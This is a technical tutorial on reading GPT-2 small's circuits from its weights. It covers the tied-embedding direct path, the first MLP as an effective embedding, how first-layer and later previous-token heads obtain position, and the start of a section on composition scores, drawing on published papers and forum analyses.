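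The folded and centered weights are suited to reading circuits from matrix products, because they correspond to the toy equations once the query bias is added and σ is taken into account. They are not suited to every purpose. A tutorial for Tuned Lens, a tool that turns the residual stream of intermediate layers into predictions, loads GPT-2 small with LayerNorm folding switched off, because the tool applies the final LayerNorm itself.

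## The first MLP as an extended embedding

Unlike in the toy model, the direct path W_E W_U in GPT-2 small cannot be a table of bigram statistics. GPT-2 small uses tied embeddings, so the direct path is W_E W_E^T, which is symmetric and gives "Barack Obama" and "Obama Barack" the same score.

### What the direct path computes

The final LayerNorm loosens the symmetry a little. In a model with nothing between the embedding and the unembedding, the logit of output token t after input token s would be

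logit(t after s) = (1/σ_s) e_s C diag(gain) e_t^T + bias e_t^T

C adds only a small correction, the bias adds a constant for each output token, and σ_s divides the whole row for s by one number.

A three-word cycle shows how little these corrections help. "Of the", "the end" and "end of" are all common in English, while "the of", "end the" and "of end" are rare. Suppose that σ is the same for every token and leave out the centering term. The logit is then a symmetric part plus a constant for the output token, and going round the cycle in either direction adds up the same three symmetric parts and the same three constants. The softmax normalises each row separately, but both directions use each row once, so

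P(the | of) × P(end | the) × P(of | end) = P(end | of) × P(the | end) × P(of | the)

In English, the left side is far larger than the right. At best, such a table can model a language with the same statistics when read backwards. Letting σ vary breaks the exact equality, but only by stretching or flattening whole rows, so it can't store the fact that one particular word follows another.

The table most strongly encodes the input token itself. The diagonal entry for s is the squared length of e_s, and the entry for another token t is the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Ignoring LayerNorm, the entry for t can exceed the entry for s only if t's vector is long enough to make up for the angle. The vectors for " car" and " cars" have a cosine of about 0.72, so the vector for " cars" would need to be about 39% longer than the one for " car" to have the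 larger entry. In a forum discussion, one researcher who applied a softmax to W_E W_E^T reported that the top output was almost always the input token. This observation is informal and has no published error rate, but it matches what we would expect from the geometry.

A language model gains almost nothing from predicting that each word will immediately repeat, so something else in GPT-2 small has to outweigh this path. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) considered whether this is why the model has negative heads, which lower the logits of tokens that earlier layers predict and that already occur in the text. They offer this as one of three speculative explanations, and they doubt it partly because weaker negative heads also occur in Pythia models, which have separate embedding and unembedding matrices. They also note that function words such as "of" have shorter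 vectors than the average token, so their diagonal entries are small and there is less repetition to suppress.

### How an MLP gets around the symmetry

An MLP reads with one matrix and writes with another, so it can treat a pair of tokens differently depending on their order. For example, a neuron with input weights along the vector for "Barack" and output weights along the vector for "Obama" makes "Obama" more likely after "Barack" but has no effect on "Barack" after "Obama". GPT-2 small's first MLP has 3,072 neurons for 50,257 tokens, so it can't give each pair its own neuron, but it can combine neurons to approximate an asymmetric table of token pairs.

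Interpretability researchers have taken up a proposal that goes further than bigrams, namely that the first MLP finishes embedding the token. Later layers would then identify the token at a position mainly from what this MLP wrote there, and much less from the token's row of W_E. Tied embeddings suggest a possible reason, since the same direction in the residual stream would otherwise have to mean both "the current token is Obama" and "the next token is Obama". By writing the current token in new directions, the first MLP could leave the old ones free for predictions. No experiment has tested whether this is why training produced the arrangement.

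If the proposal is right, the analyst should replace W_E with a table of what the first MLP writes for each token. With centered embeddings and folded weights, the recipe for a token t is short:

1. Take the row e_t of the embedding matrix.
2. Divide it by its standard deviation, σ.
3. Compute the neurons, h_t = GELU(e_t W'_in / σ + b'_in), which gives 3,072 numbers.
4. Write the result back to 768 dimensions: m_t = h_t W_out + b_out.

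Stacking the vectors m_t for the whole vocabulary gives a table M of 50,257 rows and 768 columns, or about 38.6 million numbers. A laptop can compute it in seconds. The computation uses no text, and each row depends on only one token, so the analysis still works from the weights even though it now includes a non-linear step.

M then replaces W_E wherever a circuit begins at a token, except in layer 0, where heads run before the MLP and so keep W_E. For a head in layer 1 or later, the attention table becomes M W'_QK M^T and the output table becomes M W'_OV W_U. The matching and copying tests for induction heads use these forms. The output table still ends in W_U because GPT-2 small turns its final vector into logits with W_U = W_E^T.

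The rows of M differ in length, and the LayerNorm before the later head would rescale them. McDougall and colleagues, who call M the effective embedding, therefore scaled every query and key input to length √768 before computing scores. They left out the query and key biases after checking that these barely changed the result for the head they studied, L10H7. A query bias can reorder the sources, so that check is worth repeating for each new head.

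### Four ways to compute the table

The recipe above switches off the first attention layer and keeps only what the MLP adds. McDougall and colleagues used this version for most of their weight-level analysis, but published work on GPT-2 small has not settled on one.

One could add the embedding back and use e_t + m_t, since both vectors are in the residual stream when layer 1 reads it. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) did something close to this to test whether certain heads copy names. It took the whole residual stream after the first MLP at a name's position in a real sentence and passed it through each head's OV circuit. These vectors contain e_t and m_t, but also a position vector and whatever the first attention layer added from the rest of the sentence. A name's vector changes with the sentence, so there is no single row for each name.

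A third choice keeps the first attention layer but lets the token attend only to itself. The softmax in each head then gives that token a weight of one, so head h writes e_t W'_OV^h / σ. The sum over the twelve heads is a linear function of the normalised embedding plus a constant, and the MLP receives this sum together with e_t. McDougall and colleagues used a similar method as a more faithful alternative to M. They blocked all attention except to the current token and the start token, and recorded the residual stream just before L10H7. The result, which they call the context-free residual state, includes the contributions of every earlier layer.

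The easiest version to code is running the model on a single token. A lone token can attend only to itself, so this resembles the third choice but doesn't require editing attention. However, the token is then at position 0, where GPT-2 small's residual vector has an abnormally large norm. Adding a start token in front moves the token of interest to position 1, but the heads in layer 0 can then attend to the start token.

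| Vector for token t | What it contains | Use in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| MLP output alone | m_t, with attention off | McDougall and colleagues, main analysis |
| MLP output plus embedding | e_t + m_t | Wang and colleagues use the full stream at this point, including position and context |
| Attention to itself only | Embedding, layer-0 heads and an MLP output that reflects both | McDougall and colleagues, also allowing the start token and running on to layer 10 |
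| Run on a single token | The same, plus the position vector and unusual norm of position 0 | A quick check; neither paper relies on it |

The third version suits some heads in layer 0 better than others. L0H1 and L0H5 attend to earlier copies of the current token, and when there are none, they attend mostly to the token itself, as the calculation assumes. Heads such as L0H7 usually attend to the tokens just before, so this assumption misrepresents them. Switching the attention layer off misrepresents both kinds of head, but it adds nothing false. If a circuit appears under one version but not another, the analyst has learned that the result depends on how the table was built, and can't yet attribute the circuit to the head.

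### Evidence that later layers use it

The best-known ablation comes from Wang and colleagues, who studied indirect object identification, where the model has to end a sentence about John giving Mary a drink with Mary's name. They measured the logit of the right name (Mary) minus the logit of the wrong one (John), which averages 3.56 in GPT-2 small. To knock out an MLP, they replaced its output with its average over sentences with the same templates but three unrelated names. This removes information about which names occur and which is repeated, but keeps the sentence's grammar.

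Knocking out the first MLP reversed the sign of the difference, so the model favoured the wrong name. Knocking out any other single MLP did not seem to matter much. The raw embeddings of the names were still in the residual stream, which suggests the later attention heads couldn't work from those alone.

In the same appendix, Wang and colleagues knocked out the other eleven MLPs together, and the difference fell to −1.1, about as bad as losing the first. So the first MLP is special in that no other layer makes up for its loss, but the other MLPs contribute to this task too. Ablation also doesn't show what a layer writes, only that the model performs badly without it. If the first MLP wrote some other information that every later layer needed, instead of the current token, the numbers would have been the same.

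McDougall and colleagues report a more direct experiment, based on a finding they credit to Ryan Greenblatt. They let the first MLP read the token embedding as usual, then subtracted W_E from the residual stream so that neither the eleven later layers nor the unembedding could use it. On the first 1,024 tokens of 3,000 OpenWebText documents, this lowered the loss very slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044.

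This is also the strongest evidence against reading the direct path as a bigram table. If W_E W_U supplied statistics that the model needed, deleting the path should have raised the loss. Tied embeddings may explain why training had not already found the gain from removing it. Training could not reduce the embedding's contribution to the final logits without also changing the matrix that produces those logits, whereas the experiment removes the contribution and leaves the matrix unchanged.

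The experiment removed the embedding but left the output of the first attention layer, where some heads copy the current token's embedding through their OV circuits. Later layers could therefore have got the token's identity from those heads as well as from the MLP. The small change in loss also doesn't show that the direct path had no effect. The first MLP might write a vector that cancels the path's tendency to repeat the input token. Deleting W_E would then leave an unneeded penalty on repeating the input token, which would raise the loss only slightly because text seldom repeats a token immediately.

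In sentences of the Mary and John kind, the head L10H7 attends more to the right name than to the first mention of the wrong one. McDougall and colleagues split this difference in attention score into a sum of terms, one for each pair of components that could supply the query and the key. The largest terms paired the output of the first MLP, on the key side, with two heads from layer 9 on the query side. L10H7 therefore relies heavily on the first MLP's output to identify the name at a position, even though nine layers lie between them.

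They also checked whether the table predicts behaviour on ordinary text. L10H7 lowers the logit of the token it attends to. In the output table built from M, the attended token was among the ten whose logits fell most for 84.7% of the vocabulary. Across pairs of OpenWebText positions with L10H7 attention above 10%, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.2% of cases. The first percentage counts vocabulary entries and the second counts occurrences in text, but their closeness supports using the table as an input to OV circuits.

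The table worked less well for attention. On the 5% of predictions where L10H7 was most useful, McDougall and colleagues took the two tokens it attended to most, excluding the start token, and kept only the component of each key input along that token's row of M. Attention to those tokens initially averaged 0.21, and the median change was a drop of 0.09. A quarter of the drops were 0.19 or larger. When they used the context-free residual state instead of M, the median drop was 0.06. Some of what M misses therefore depends on the token itself, as processed by the layers in between, and some must come from context. M may better approximate the inputs to a head in layer 5 or 6, which has fewer layers between it and the first MLP, but this experiment did not test such a head.

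Claims in forum discussions go further than these measurements. One researcher wrote, with medium confidence, that the first attention layer isn't used for much and that the first MLP holds most of the information about the token at each position. The researcher also wrote that ablating this MLP destroys the model's performance, unlike ablating any other, but had not checked this in larger GPT-2 models. The ablation claim agrees with the published result on names, though the claim about the attention layer fits less well with what others have since found in that layer's weights.

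Neither the papers nor the remarks report how much of the first MLP's output the current token determines, which would settle how far M can stand in for the MLP's actual output. A simple way to measure this would be to run GPT-2 small on a large sample of text, group the MLP's outputs by current token, and divide the variance within groups by the total variance. A ratio near zero would mean that one vector per token is almost enough. The group averages would also form a table, and comparing it with M would show how much the choice of ablation distorts M's rows. However, that table would depend on the text and would have poor estimates for rare tokens.

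### What the first attention layer adds

Twelve heads move information between positions before the first MLP runs, and M leaves all of this out. Two kinds of head show what is missing.

A duplicate-token head attends from a token to earlier copies of the same token. Wang and colleagues identified L0H1 and L3H0 as duplicate-token heads and confirmed this on sequences of 100 random tokens repeated once. Both were among the three heads that attended most from a token in the second half to its copy in the first. L0H10 did not stand out in this test. On ordinary text it attends strongly to the current token, but when that token is a name that occurred before, it attends to the earlier occurrence. Wang and colleagues call it a fuzzy duplicate-token head. A forum analysis of the folded weights adds L0H5, which spreads its attention fairly evenly over all copies of a token. L0H1 and L0H10 attend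 much more to recent copies, though only about a quarter of L0H10's attention goes to repeats.

For the token's identity, these heads do no harm to the table. Whether L0H5 attends to the current token or to a copy 300 positions back, it reads the same row of W_E, so it writes nearly the same thing about the token. What changes is position, because the OV circuit moves position vectors as well. If a token occurs at positions 200 and 500 and L0H5 divides its attention equally between the two, then at position 500 it writes a transformed version of

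(p_200 + p_500) / 2

where for a token without an earlier copy it would use p_500. A neuron in the first MLP can respond to the difference and so detect that a token has occurred before. The forum analysis found several neurons whose weights from L0H5's position signal have the right shape for this. One of them, number 1168, tends to fire on words that recur every paragraph or so, though its author did not determine what later layers do with it.

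The information matters in at least one task. Wang and colleagues assembled a circuit of 26 heads that reached a logit difference of about 3.1 on the name task, 87% of the full model's. Without L0H1, L0H10 and L3H0, the circuit reached only 0.60. Restoring L0H1 alone raised this to 1.90, and restoring L0H10 alone raised it to 1.66. An analysis that replaced every input with a row of M would completely miss what the two layer-0 heads contribute, because no single token determines whether a name has occurred before.

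The other kind of head joins the pieces of a word or name. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Libertarian" into "Liber" and "tarian", and later layers need some representation of the whole word, a process known as detokenization. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, looked for its beginnings in the layer-0 weights without running the model. Every input to this layer is a token vector plus a position vector, so they could multiply out the attention score, with LayerNorm's scale included:

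score = (1 / (σ_d σ_s)) (e_d + p_d) W'_QK (e_s + p_s)^T + (1 / σ_s) b'_Q W'_K^T (e_s + p_s)^T

This gives six terms. One compares the two tokens, one compares the two positions, and two compare a token with a position. The last two come from the query bias and favour certain source tokens or source positions regardless of the destination.

The token–token term is the table W_E W'_QK W_E^T with LayerNorm's scales applied. For the token "iens", L0H7 gives its highest scores to " sap" and "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". For " Jackson", it gives high scores to " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael". For "tarian", L0H4 scores "Liber" highest. The direct path cannot hold bigram statistics, but this term does, because the learned matrix between the two copies of W_E breaks the symmetry. Here the statistics indicate which earlier token belongs with the current one.

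Kamoda and colleagues counted all the bigrams in OpenWebText and measured how well each head's token–token scores separate the tokens that often precede a given token from those that don't. They used AUROC, which is 0.5 for a ranking no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. L0H7 scored 0.88, L0H11 0.81 and L0H6 0.79, while L0H1 scored only 0.40 and L0H5 0.29. Heads that attend to copies of the current token should score badly, since a word rarely follows itself, and L0H1's table of scores does have a clear diagonal. Wang and colleagues had reported that they had no time to check L0H1's QK circuit against the token embeddings, and this diagonal supplies that part of the check.

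Kamoda and colleagues also removed each of the six terms in turn and measured how much the attention changed on real text. The two mixed terms mattered least. The bias term for source tokens mattered a good deal. In L0H7, its correlation with word frequency is −0.68, so the head attends more to rare words regardless of the current token. The position terms increase attention to nearby tokens. Together, the terms make L0H7 attend to nearby earlier tokens that are likely to be the first half of the current word or phrase.

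The first MLP therefore often receives information about more than one token. At "iens" in "sapiens", its input includes something about " sap", but M's row for "iens" is computed from the word-ending alone, an input that would hardly ever occur in practice. The table should therefore be more reliable for whole-word tokens than for fragments. It is unclear how much this matters for any given head, because the attention scores alone do not show how the MLP uses the pieces. Kamoda and colleagues also do not explain how the model avoids joining a complete word to its neighbour, as a head that always attended to close predecessors would do.

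### Position and the non-linear step

M leaves out the position vector, which affects the first MLP even when a token has no relevant context. Token and position vectors in GPT-2 small are nearly perpendicular, and beyond the first hundred or so positions the position vectors all have a length of about 3.35. A token vector of length 4 plus its position vector therefore has length √(4² + 3.35²), or about 5.2, and LayerNorm divides by a number proportional to this length. Omitting the position vector makes the token's part of the normalised input about 30% larger than it would be on real text, before counting what the attention heads add. Each neuron then applies GELU, which is nonlinear, so the error in M isn't a uniform 30% that a later LayerNorm could undo.

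A simple precaution is to compute M at several positions, say 100, 500 and 900, and check whether the conclusions hold. Averaging the MLP's outputs over positions is safer than giving it an average position vector, because the MLP's output for an average input differs from its average output.

Because the MLP is non-linear, no 768 by 768 matrix turns W_E into M in general. M is therefore a new lookup table rather than a change of coordinates, and path expansion has to start afresh from it. A direction with a known meaning in W_E, such as the difference between singular and plural nouns, need not correspond to any one direction in M. Adding a "Michael" term to the row for " Jackson" also doesn't give the MLP's response to " Jackson" after " Michael", because the same neurons combine both inputs non-linearly.

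### Reading the weights through the raw embedding

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, instead interpreted the weights of every layer through the raw embedding matrix. For attention heads, they computed the equivalents of W_E W_QK W_E^T and W_E W_OV W_E^T and listed the pairs of tokens with the largest entries. For MLPs, they multiplied each neuron's input and output weights by the embedding matrix to see which tokens those weights resemble. They worked mostly on GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and 384 heads, and included some examples from the small and large models.

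The lists often make sense. Some heads link word parts, and others link words by gender, geography or spelling. But Dar and colleagues chose these heads by hand, so the examples don't show how many heads are readable this way. For MLPs, they sampled neurons whose input and output weights shared at least 15% of their top 100 tokens, a condition that about 5% of neurons met.

They also ran a test on the text of 60 film reviews, comparing the top tokens of each layer's most active weight vectors with the top tokens of the residual stream after that layer. The overlap was greater than with a randomly chosen residual vector. This supports the idea that the weights and the stream share a vocabulary to some degree, but it doesn't show that the raw embedding is the best dictionary for it.

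The folding calculations bear on two simplifications that Dar and colleagues made. First, they ignored biases and LayerNorm, arguing that normalisation changes a vector's size but not its direction. That is true of the division by σ but not of the learned gain, which stretches some dimensions more than others. Second, they used the transpose of the embedding matrix where their algebra required a right inverse, a matrix that undoes the projection into the vocabulary. They did this because a person can read only the top few tokens in a list, and with an exact inverse such as the pseudo-inverse, those tokens represent the original vector poorly.

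The right matrix for analysing a head depends on what the residual stream contains when the head reads it. Dar and colleagues justify their method by noting that one can treat the stream at any layer as the final one and read off a prediction. In that sense, the raw matrix represents predicted tokens. It is the right choice for what a head writes towards the logits, and it can also be right for what a head reads. McDougall and colleagues found that L10H7's query responds to the token that the model is about to predict, so they used the unembedding on the query side and M on the key side. With this choice, 95.7% of tokens had their highest score on the diagonal, while the match was much worse with M on both sides. By contrast, duplicate-token heads, which compare one current token with another, matched much better with M on both sides.

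GPT-2 small uses W_E for both the current token and the predicted one, so a formula such as W_E W_QK W_E^T does not show which the analyst meant. An untied model has a separate matrix for each, so the formula would make this clear. In layer 0, the heads read exactly the raw embedding, so Kamoda and colleagues were right to use it there. From layer 1 on, the analyst has to choose a table for each side of each circuit, and a weak diagonal may only mean that they chose the wrong one.

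## How previous-token heads find the previous position

The induction circuit needs an earlier head that attends one position back. That head needs an input that differs between neighbouring positions, which a table of token vectors such as W_E or M doesn't provide. In the toy exercise, the position vectors provide it, and a student can confirm this with one matrix product. In GPT-2 small, the same product explains part of what a few first-layer heads do, but it doesn't explain L4H11, the head that attends to the previous token most consistently.

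### The stripe test in the toy model

Stack the position vectors as the rows of a matrix P. The toy procedure passes them through a head's QK circuit:

P W_QK P^T

Rows stand for destination positions and columns for source positions. The student divides each entry by the square root of the head's dimension, masks every source that comes after its destination, and applies a softmax to each row. For a previous-token head, the largest entry in each row should be one place to the left of the diagonal, so a bright stripe appears just below the diagonal.

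The test works because the toy model adds position vectors directly to the inputs for queries and keys. A first-layer head has no earlier layer to read from, so these vectors are its only source of information about token order.

If the vectors are sinusoidal, a simple matrix can produce the stripe. Each pair of entries is then a point on a circle, (cos ωi, sin ωi) for position i, and moving back one position is the same rotation wherever one starts. *Induction heads*, an illustrated walkthrough of the circuit, describes the step back in this way. If W_QK applies that rotation and the scaled score has a maximum of H, the score is

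H cos(ω(d − 1 − s))

for destination d and source s, which peaks at s = d − 1. In the standard sinusoidal scheme, the fastest pair turns by one radian per position, so the sources on either side of the peak score 0.54 H. With H = 10, they trail by 4.6 and each receives about 1% as much attention as the previous token. The slower pairs separate positions that are a full turn apart.

Farrell, in *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head*, tested this on the two-layer attention-only model in TransformerLens, where the previous-token head is L0H3 (unrelated to the head with the same number in GPT-2 small). Farrell ran the model on random tokens three times, with only the position vectors, only the token embeddings, and both. From position 8, the head's average attention was as follows:

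| Input | Position 0 (start token) | Position 6 | Position 7 (previous) | Position 8 (current) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position only | Almost none | Almost none | Almost all | Almost none |
| Tokens only | Almost all | Almost none | Almost none | Almost none |
| Both | Large share | About 0.07 | Large share | About 0.07 |

The position weights explain why this head attends one position back, but not its whole attention pattern, because the start token attracts a large share of the attention through its embedding. Another head in the same layer attends two positions back. Using position alone, it puts about 0.59 of its attention on the token two back, 0.28 on the previous token and 0.10 on the token three back. Adding the token embeddings spreads the attention over roughly the last five tokens.

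Farrell also found an exception at the start of the text, where the previous-token head cannot use position alone to look back from position 1 to position 0. When the first A of a sequence A B … A was at position 0 in place of the start token, the model gave B a probability of 7.2 × 10⁻⁶, compared with an average of 0.055 when A was at position 1. Farrell suspects that the model always saw a start token in training. A student who leaves out the start token could conclude that a working circuit is broken.

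### The shape of GPT-2 small's position vectors

GPT-2 small learned its 1,024 position vectors in training. In *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, Adam Yedidia analyzed them with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Three directions account for about 90% of the variance, and in those three the vectors form a helix. Positions 0 and 1023 are outliers, and the first hundred or so positions are spaced further apart and lie partly in other directions. After those first positions, the vectors have nearly constant length, as Gibson (2025) also found, so LayerNorm can distort them only to a limited extent.

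Some entries of the position vectors rise or fall almost linearly with position, and these give the helix its axis. Others oscillate with a period of about 512 positions, half the context window, and give it its two turns. A forum analysis of the layer-0 weights found that setting all but about 60 of the 768 entries to zero left the loss nearly unchanged.

On such a helix, moving back a fixed number of positions is again a rotation, now combined with a small shift along the axis. In principle, a QK matrix could therefore prefer any fixed offset, as in the toy model. This is difficult because the helix turns so slowly. With a period of 512, ω is 0.0123 radians per position and cos ω is 0.999925, so the score formula above gives the previous token an advantage of only 0.000075 H over its neighbours. H would have to be about 13,300 for that advantage to equal 1.

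The same circle can separate neighbouring positions with a much smaller H if the query points along the tangent to the helix at the current position, in the direction of later positions. The score is then H sin(ω(s − d)), which rises by about 0.0123 H per step forward near the current position, so an H of 81 is enough for a difference of 1 between neighbours. This idealised calculation leaves out the remaining 10% of the variance, which could contain finer distinctions, but it shows why a slope is easier to learn than a peak.

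A rising slope favours the latest available source, which is the current token because GPT-2 masks all later positions. If scores rise by 1 per position, the current token gets 63% of the attention and the previous token 23%. A head with such a slope must also attend less to the current token to become a previous-token head.

### What position explains in the first layer

Two of the six terms that Kamoda and colleagues separated in layer 0 depend only on position. One multiplies the query bias by the source's position vector, and it rises almost linearly towards later positions over nearly the whole context. This resembles ALiBi, which adds a penalty proportional to distance to a model's attention scores. The other term compares the two position vectors. It oscillates, but is also high for nearby sources. When they added the two terms and applied the softmax, attention concentrated on the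 nearest tokens and the oscillation almost disappeared.

The linear term would be missing from a student's table. P W_QK P^T contains no query bias, so the version for GPT-2 small has to be

P W'_QK P^T + 1 b'_Q W'_K^T P^T

where 1 is a column of ones. The omission can be large. In L0H0, according to the forum analysis, the bias term separates positions 150 and 500 by more than 20. Seen from position 500, the comparison term favours sources around position 150 over the most recent tokens by about 3. A table without the bias would suggest that the head looks hundreds of tokens back.

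The bias slope is steepest in L0H3 and L0H7, with L0H4 not far behind. *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2*, also by Gibson, finds that these three heads attend mainly to the last five tokens. It factors each attention weight into a part for position and a part for content:

attention to i = pos_i f_i / Σ_j pos_j f_j

Here pos_i is the attention that position i would get if every token in the text were the same, and f_i is a factor for the token at i. For L0H3, L0H4 and L0H7, the positional part has nearly the same shape wherever the destination is. In six other heads (0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10), this part decays over roughly 50 tokens.

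LayerNorm's scale depends on token and position together, so their effects on attention can't be separated exactly. According to a revised version of *Positional kernels of attention heads*, approximating that scale typically moves about 5% of a head's attention to other tokens, which is too little to see in a plot. So in the first layer, the effect of position on attention can be estimated well from the weights, without running the model on text.

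But the positional part alone doesn't always predict where a head attends. On OpenWebText, Kamoda and colleagues found that L0H7's average attention from position 500 followed the curve predicted from position, while L0H1 attended mostly to the current token. L0H1 probably does this because its token table has a strong diagonal. Even L0H7 is only loosely a previous-token head, because which of the last few tokens it attends to depends on its token table.

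### Yedidia's experiments on L4H11

Yedidia also studied the clearest previous-token heads, which come after the first layer. To remove fine distinctions between the position vectors, he first divided the 1,024 vectors into groups of ten neighbours and replaced each vector with its group's average.

GPT-2 small's output hardly changed. In a prompt that asked it to repeat quoted strings, the model still gave more than 99% probability to " apple" or a variant when the string was " apple orange", and more than 99% to " orange" when the order was reversed. Group sizes of 5 and 20 also did little harm, but performance began to break down at around 50 or 100. The attention patterns of L2H2, L3H3 and L4H11 stayed almost the same, although the model's position vectors no longer distinguished most neighbouring positions.

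Something else must mark the order of tokens, and Yedidia proposed the causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. A head that attends evenly to all of these positions averages over one more token at each step, so its output changes from one position to the next.

Suppose, for example, that one coordinate equals 0 at positions 0 to 9, 1 at positions 10 to 19, and so on, as it might after Yedidia's averaging. Positions 505 and 506 both have the value 50. The average over all positions so far is 24.80 at position 505 and 24.85 at position 506, and keeps rising by about 0.05 per position. An evenly attending head that copies this coordinate therefore restores a smooth slope, about half as steep as the original. The toy model cannot restore the slope this way because its values contain no position vectors.

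To test the idea, Yedidia restored the original position vectors and changed attention. In layers 0 to 3, he zeroed the attention from every fifth position to the one just before it. This disrupted L4H11's pattern. He concluded that the head depends on information that earlier layers wrote to the residual stream, and that the model may use the position vectors only for approximate location.

This experiment shows dependence on earlier attention but doesn't show what that attention supplies, because blocking it both changes the output of evenly attending heads and stops L2H2, L3H3 and other early previous-token heads from working at the affected positions. The experiment also only compares attention patterns before and after blocking on a sample prompt, so it doesn't measure how much they change across many texts.

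Other work supports the role of the mask. *Positional Information Can Emerge Through Causal Attention Making Nearby Token Embeddings Similar* (Zuo et al., 2024) examines transformers without position vectors and finds that the vectors of nearby tokens become more alike than those of distant ones, even in some randomly initialised models. Later layers could use this similarity to reconstruct order. *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) examines the heads in GPT-2 small that pick out the next capital letter when the model completes an acronym such as "CEO". These heads get position mainly from attention probabilities shaped by the mask, and less from the position vectors.

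The mask can help only after at least one attention layer has run. Liu reports in *Sparse attention 4* that a one-layer attention model could not reliably copy an earlier token by its position without position vectors, but learned a previous-token head once it had them. The same seems to be true of GPT-2 small. From a quick look at the plots, Yedidia concluded that his averaging made little difference to most heads in the first two layers but did matter for L0H4 and L0H7. These are two of the three first-layer heads that attend most locally.

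### Two kinds of previous-token head after the first layer

To find candidates, Yedidia averaged each head's attention along the diagonals of its pattern, one diagonal for each distance back. In 69 of the 144 heads, the previous token received more attention than any other distance, so this loose definition covers nearly half the model. He then divided each head's second-largest diagonal by its largest, so that a lower ratio means a sharper focus on the previous token. The eleven sharpest heads by this measure are, in order of layer:

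| Head | Ratio |
|---|---|
| L1H0 | 0.47 |
| L2H2 | 0.33 |
| L2H4 | 0.46 |
| L3H2 | 0.52 |
| L3H3 | 0.33 |
| L3H7 | 0.50 |
| L4H11 | 0.01 |
| L5H6 | 0.18 |
| L6H8 | 0.43 |
| L7H0 | 0.45 |
| L8H7 | 0.51 |

If a head's attention shrinks by the same ratio with each further step back, a ratio of 0.33 means two-thirds of its attention goes to the previous token. For L4H11, the share would be 99%.

The scores before masking and softmax show two different mechanisms. In L1H0, L2H2, L2H4, L3H2, L3H3 and L3H7, scores rise towards later positions, as in the tangent calculation, but drop sharply at the current token because these heads give low scores to tokens that match it. Once later tokens are masked, the previous token has the highest score. In the earlier example, where scores rise by 1 per position, lowering the current token's score by 4 raises the previous token's share of attention from 23%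 to 61%.

Under this mechanism, the heads should fail when the same word occurs twice in a row, as in "had had", because the previous token also matches the current one and gets the same penalty. In the example, the previous token's share of attention falls to about 3%, and most of the attention moves to the token before it. L4H11 also does worse on repeated tokens, which would make sense if it depended on these heads.

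L4H11's scores, by contrast, have a bright line one step below the diagonal, like the stripe in the toy model. Yedidia argues that the line must come from earlier heads, since a head can easily attend to tokens that match the current one but has no equally direct way to attend to the token before it. He describes L4H11 as an aggregator that combines the rougher signals of the six early heads.

Yedidia found that the position information in later layers differs from the original positional embeddings, P. To measure it, he ran the model on one token repeated 1,024 times, took the residual stream before a given layer and subtracted its mean over positions. The result, which he calls the extended positional embeddings, was almost the same whichever token he repeated. At layer 2, these embeddings still form a helix in nearly the same three-dimensional space as P, with angles of only 8° to 10°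 between the main directions, but the helix itself is different. Multiplying P through L2H2's QK circuit therefore uses the wrong vectors, just as using W_E does after the first MLP.

Yedidia averaged these extended vectors in groups of ten. Doing this just before L2H2 badly damaged that head's attention pattern, but doing it just before L4H11 had little effect. So L2H2 reads fine-grained position from the extended vectors, while L4H11 relies mostly on information that earlier heads have already computed.

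The experiment doesn't identify that signal. The early heads might write the previous token's identity, which L4H11's query could match with the token at the previous position, or they might copy a position vector from one place back. Yedidia also didn't identify which evenly attending heads create the extended vectors, though there are candidates. *Positional kernels of attention heads* finds a nearly uniform positional part in L0H5 and L0H11, and many second-layer heads whose broad attention depends little on content.

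Yedidia also changed L4H11's attention to test whether the head's output matters. In a prompt where the model should repeat " ninja turtle pirate", it normally gives " turtle" a 99% probability after " ninja". He redirected L4H11's attention so that " pirate" would be marked as the token following " ninja", and doubled the head's output. The model then gave " pirate" 65% and " turtle" 26%, which is consistent with L4H11 supplying information to later induction heads. Without the doubling, the probabilities barely changed. Yedidia suspects that later layers also read the early previous-token heads directly. In the acronym task, García-Carrasco and colleagues likewise found that many heads carried information from one word to the next, including L1H0, L2H2 and L4H11.

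### Which of these heads the weights explain

The first-layer heads are the only ones whose use of position can be read from the stored weights alone, and only if the calculation includes the query bias. After that, the analyst needs other inputs:

| Heads in GPT-2 small | Where position comes from | What to compute |
|---|---|---|
| L0H3, L0H4, L0H7 | The position vectors, largely through the query bias | The table for P with the bias term, plus the token table for W_E |
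| L1H0, L2H2, L2H4, L3H2, L3H3, L3H7 | Extended position vectors, with a penalty for matching tokens | The same table with extended position vectors, plus a token table for M |
| L4H11 | Mostly the output of earlier heads | Products of its QK circuit with earlier heads' OV circuits |

The calculation for the six early heads is nearly a weight-level analysis. It requires running the model to get the extended position vectors, but only on a single repeated token. Judging from Yedidia's attention scores, the token table should have an unusually low diagonal, which would be worth checking in the weights. For later layers, *Positional kernels of attention heads* estimates the positional part by averaging each head's keys over about 500 texts, and treats the result as a heuristic.

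A student who looks only for the positional stripe could reject L2H2, because its position scores rise all the way to the current token and the step that excludes that token is in a different table. For L4H11, even a stripe in P W_QK P^T would be weak evidence, because the head kept its pattern when each group of ten positions shared a vector. Within such a group, the original position vectors cannot distinguish the previous token from its neighbours.

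## Composition scores among GPT-2 small's 144 heads

L4H11 can supply only half of an induction circuit. The other half is a later head that reads L4H11's output through its keys. In the toy exercise, the analyst looks for such links with the composition score, a single number computed from two heads' matrices without running any text. The same calculation works in GPT-2 small, but few of the highest scores there belong to the induction circuit, and folding and centering the weights changes the ranking.

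### What the score measures

The Frobenius norm of a matrix, written ‖A‖ here, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For an earlier head with matrix A and a later head with matrix B, the composition score is

score = ‖A B‖ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

A is always the earlier head's OV circuit. B is the later head's W_QK if that head uses the output in its queries, the transpose of W_QK if it uses the output in its keys, and W_OV if it uses the output in its values. The score lies between 0 and 1, and multiplying either matrix by a constant doesn't change it.

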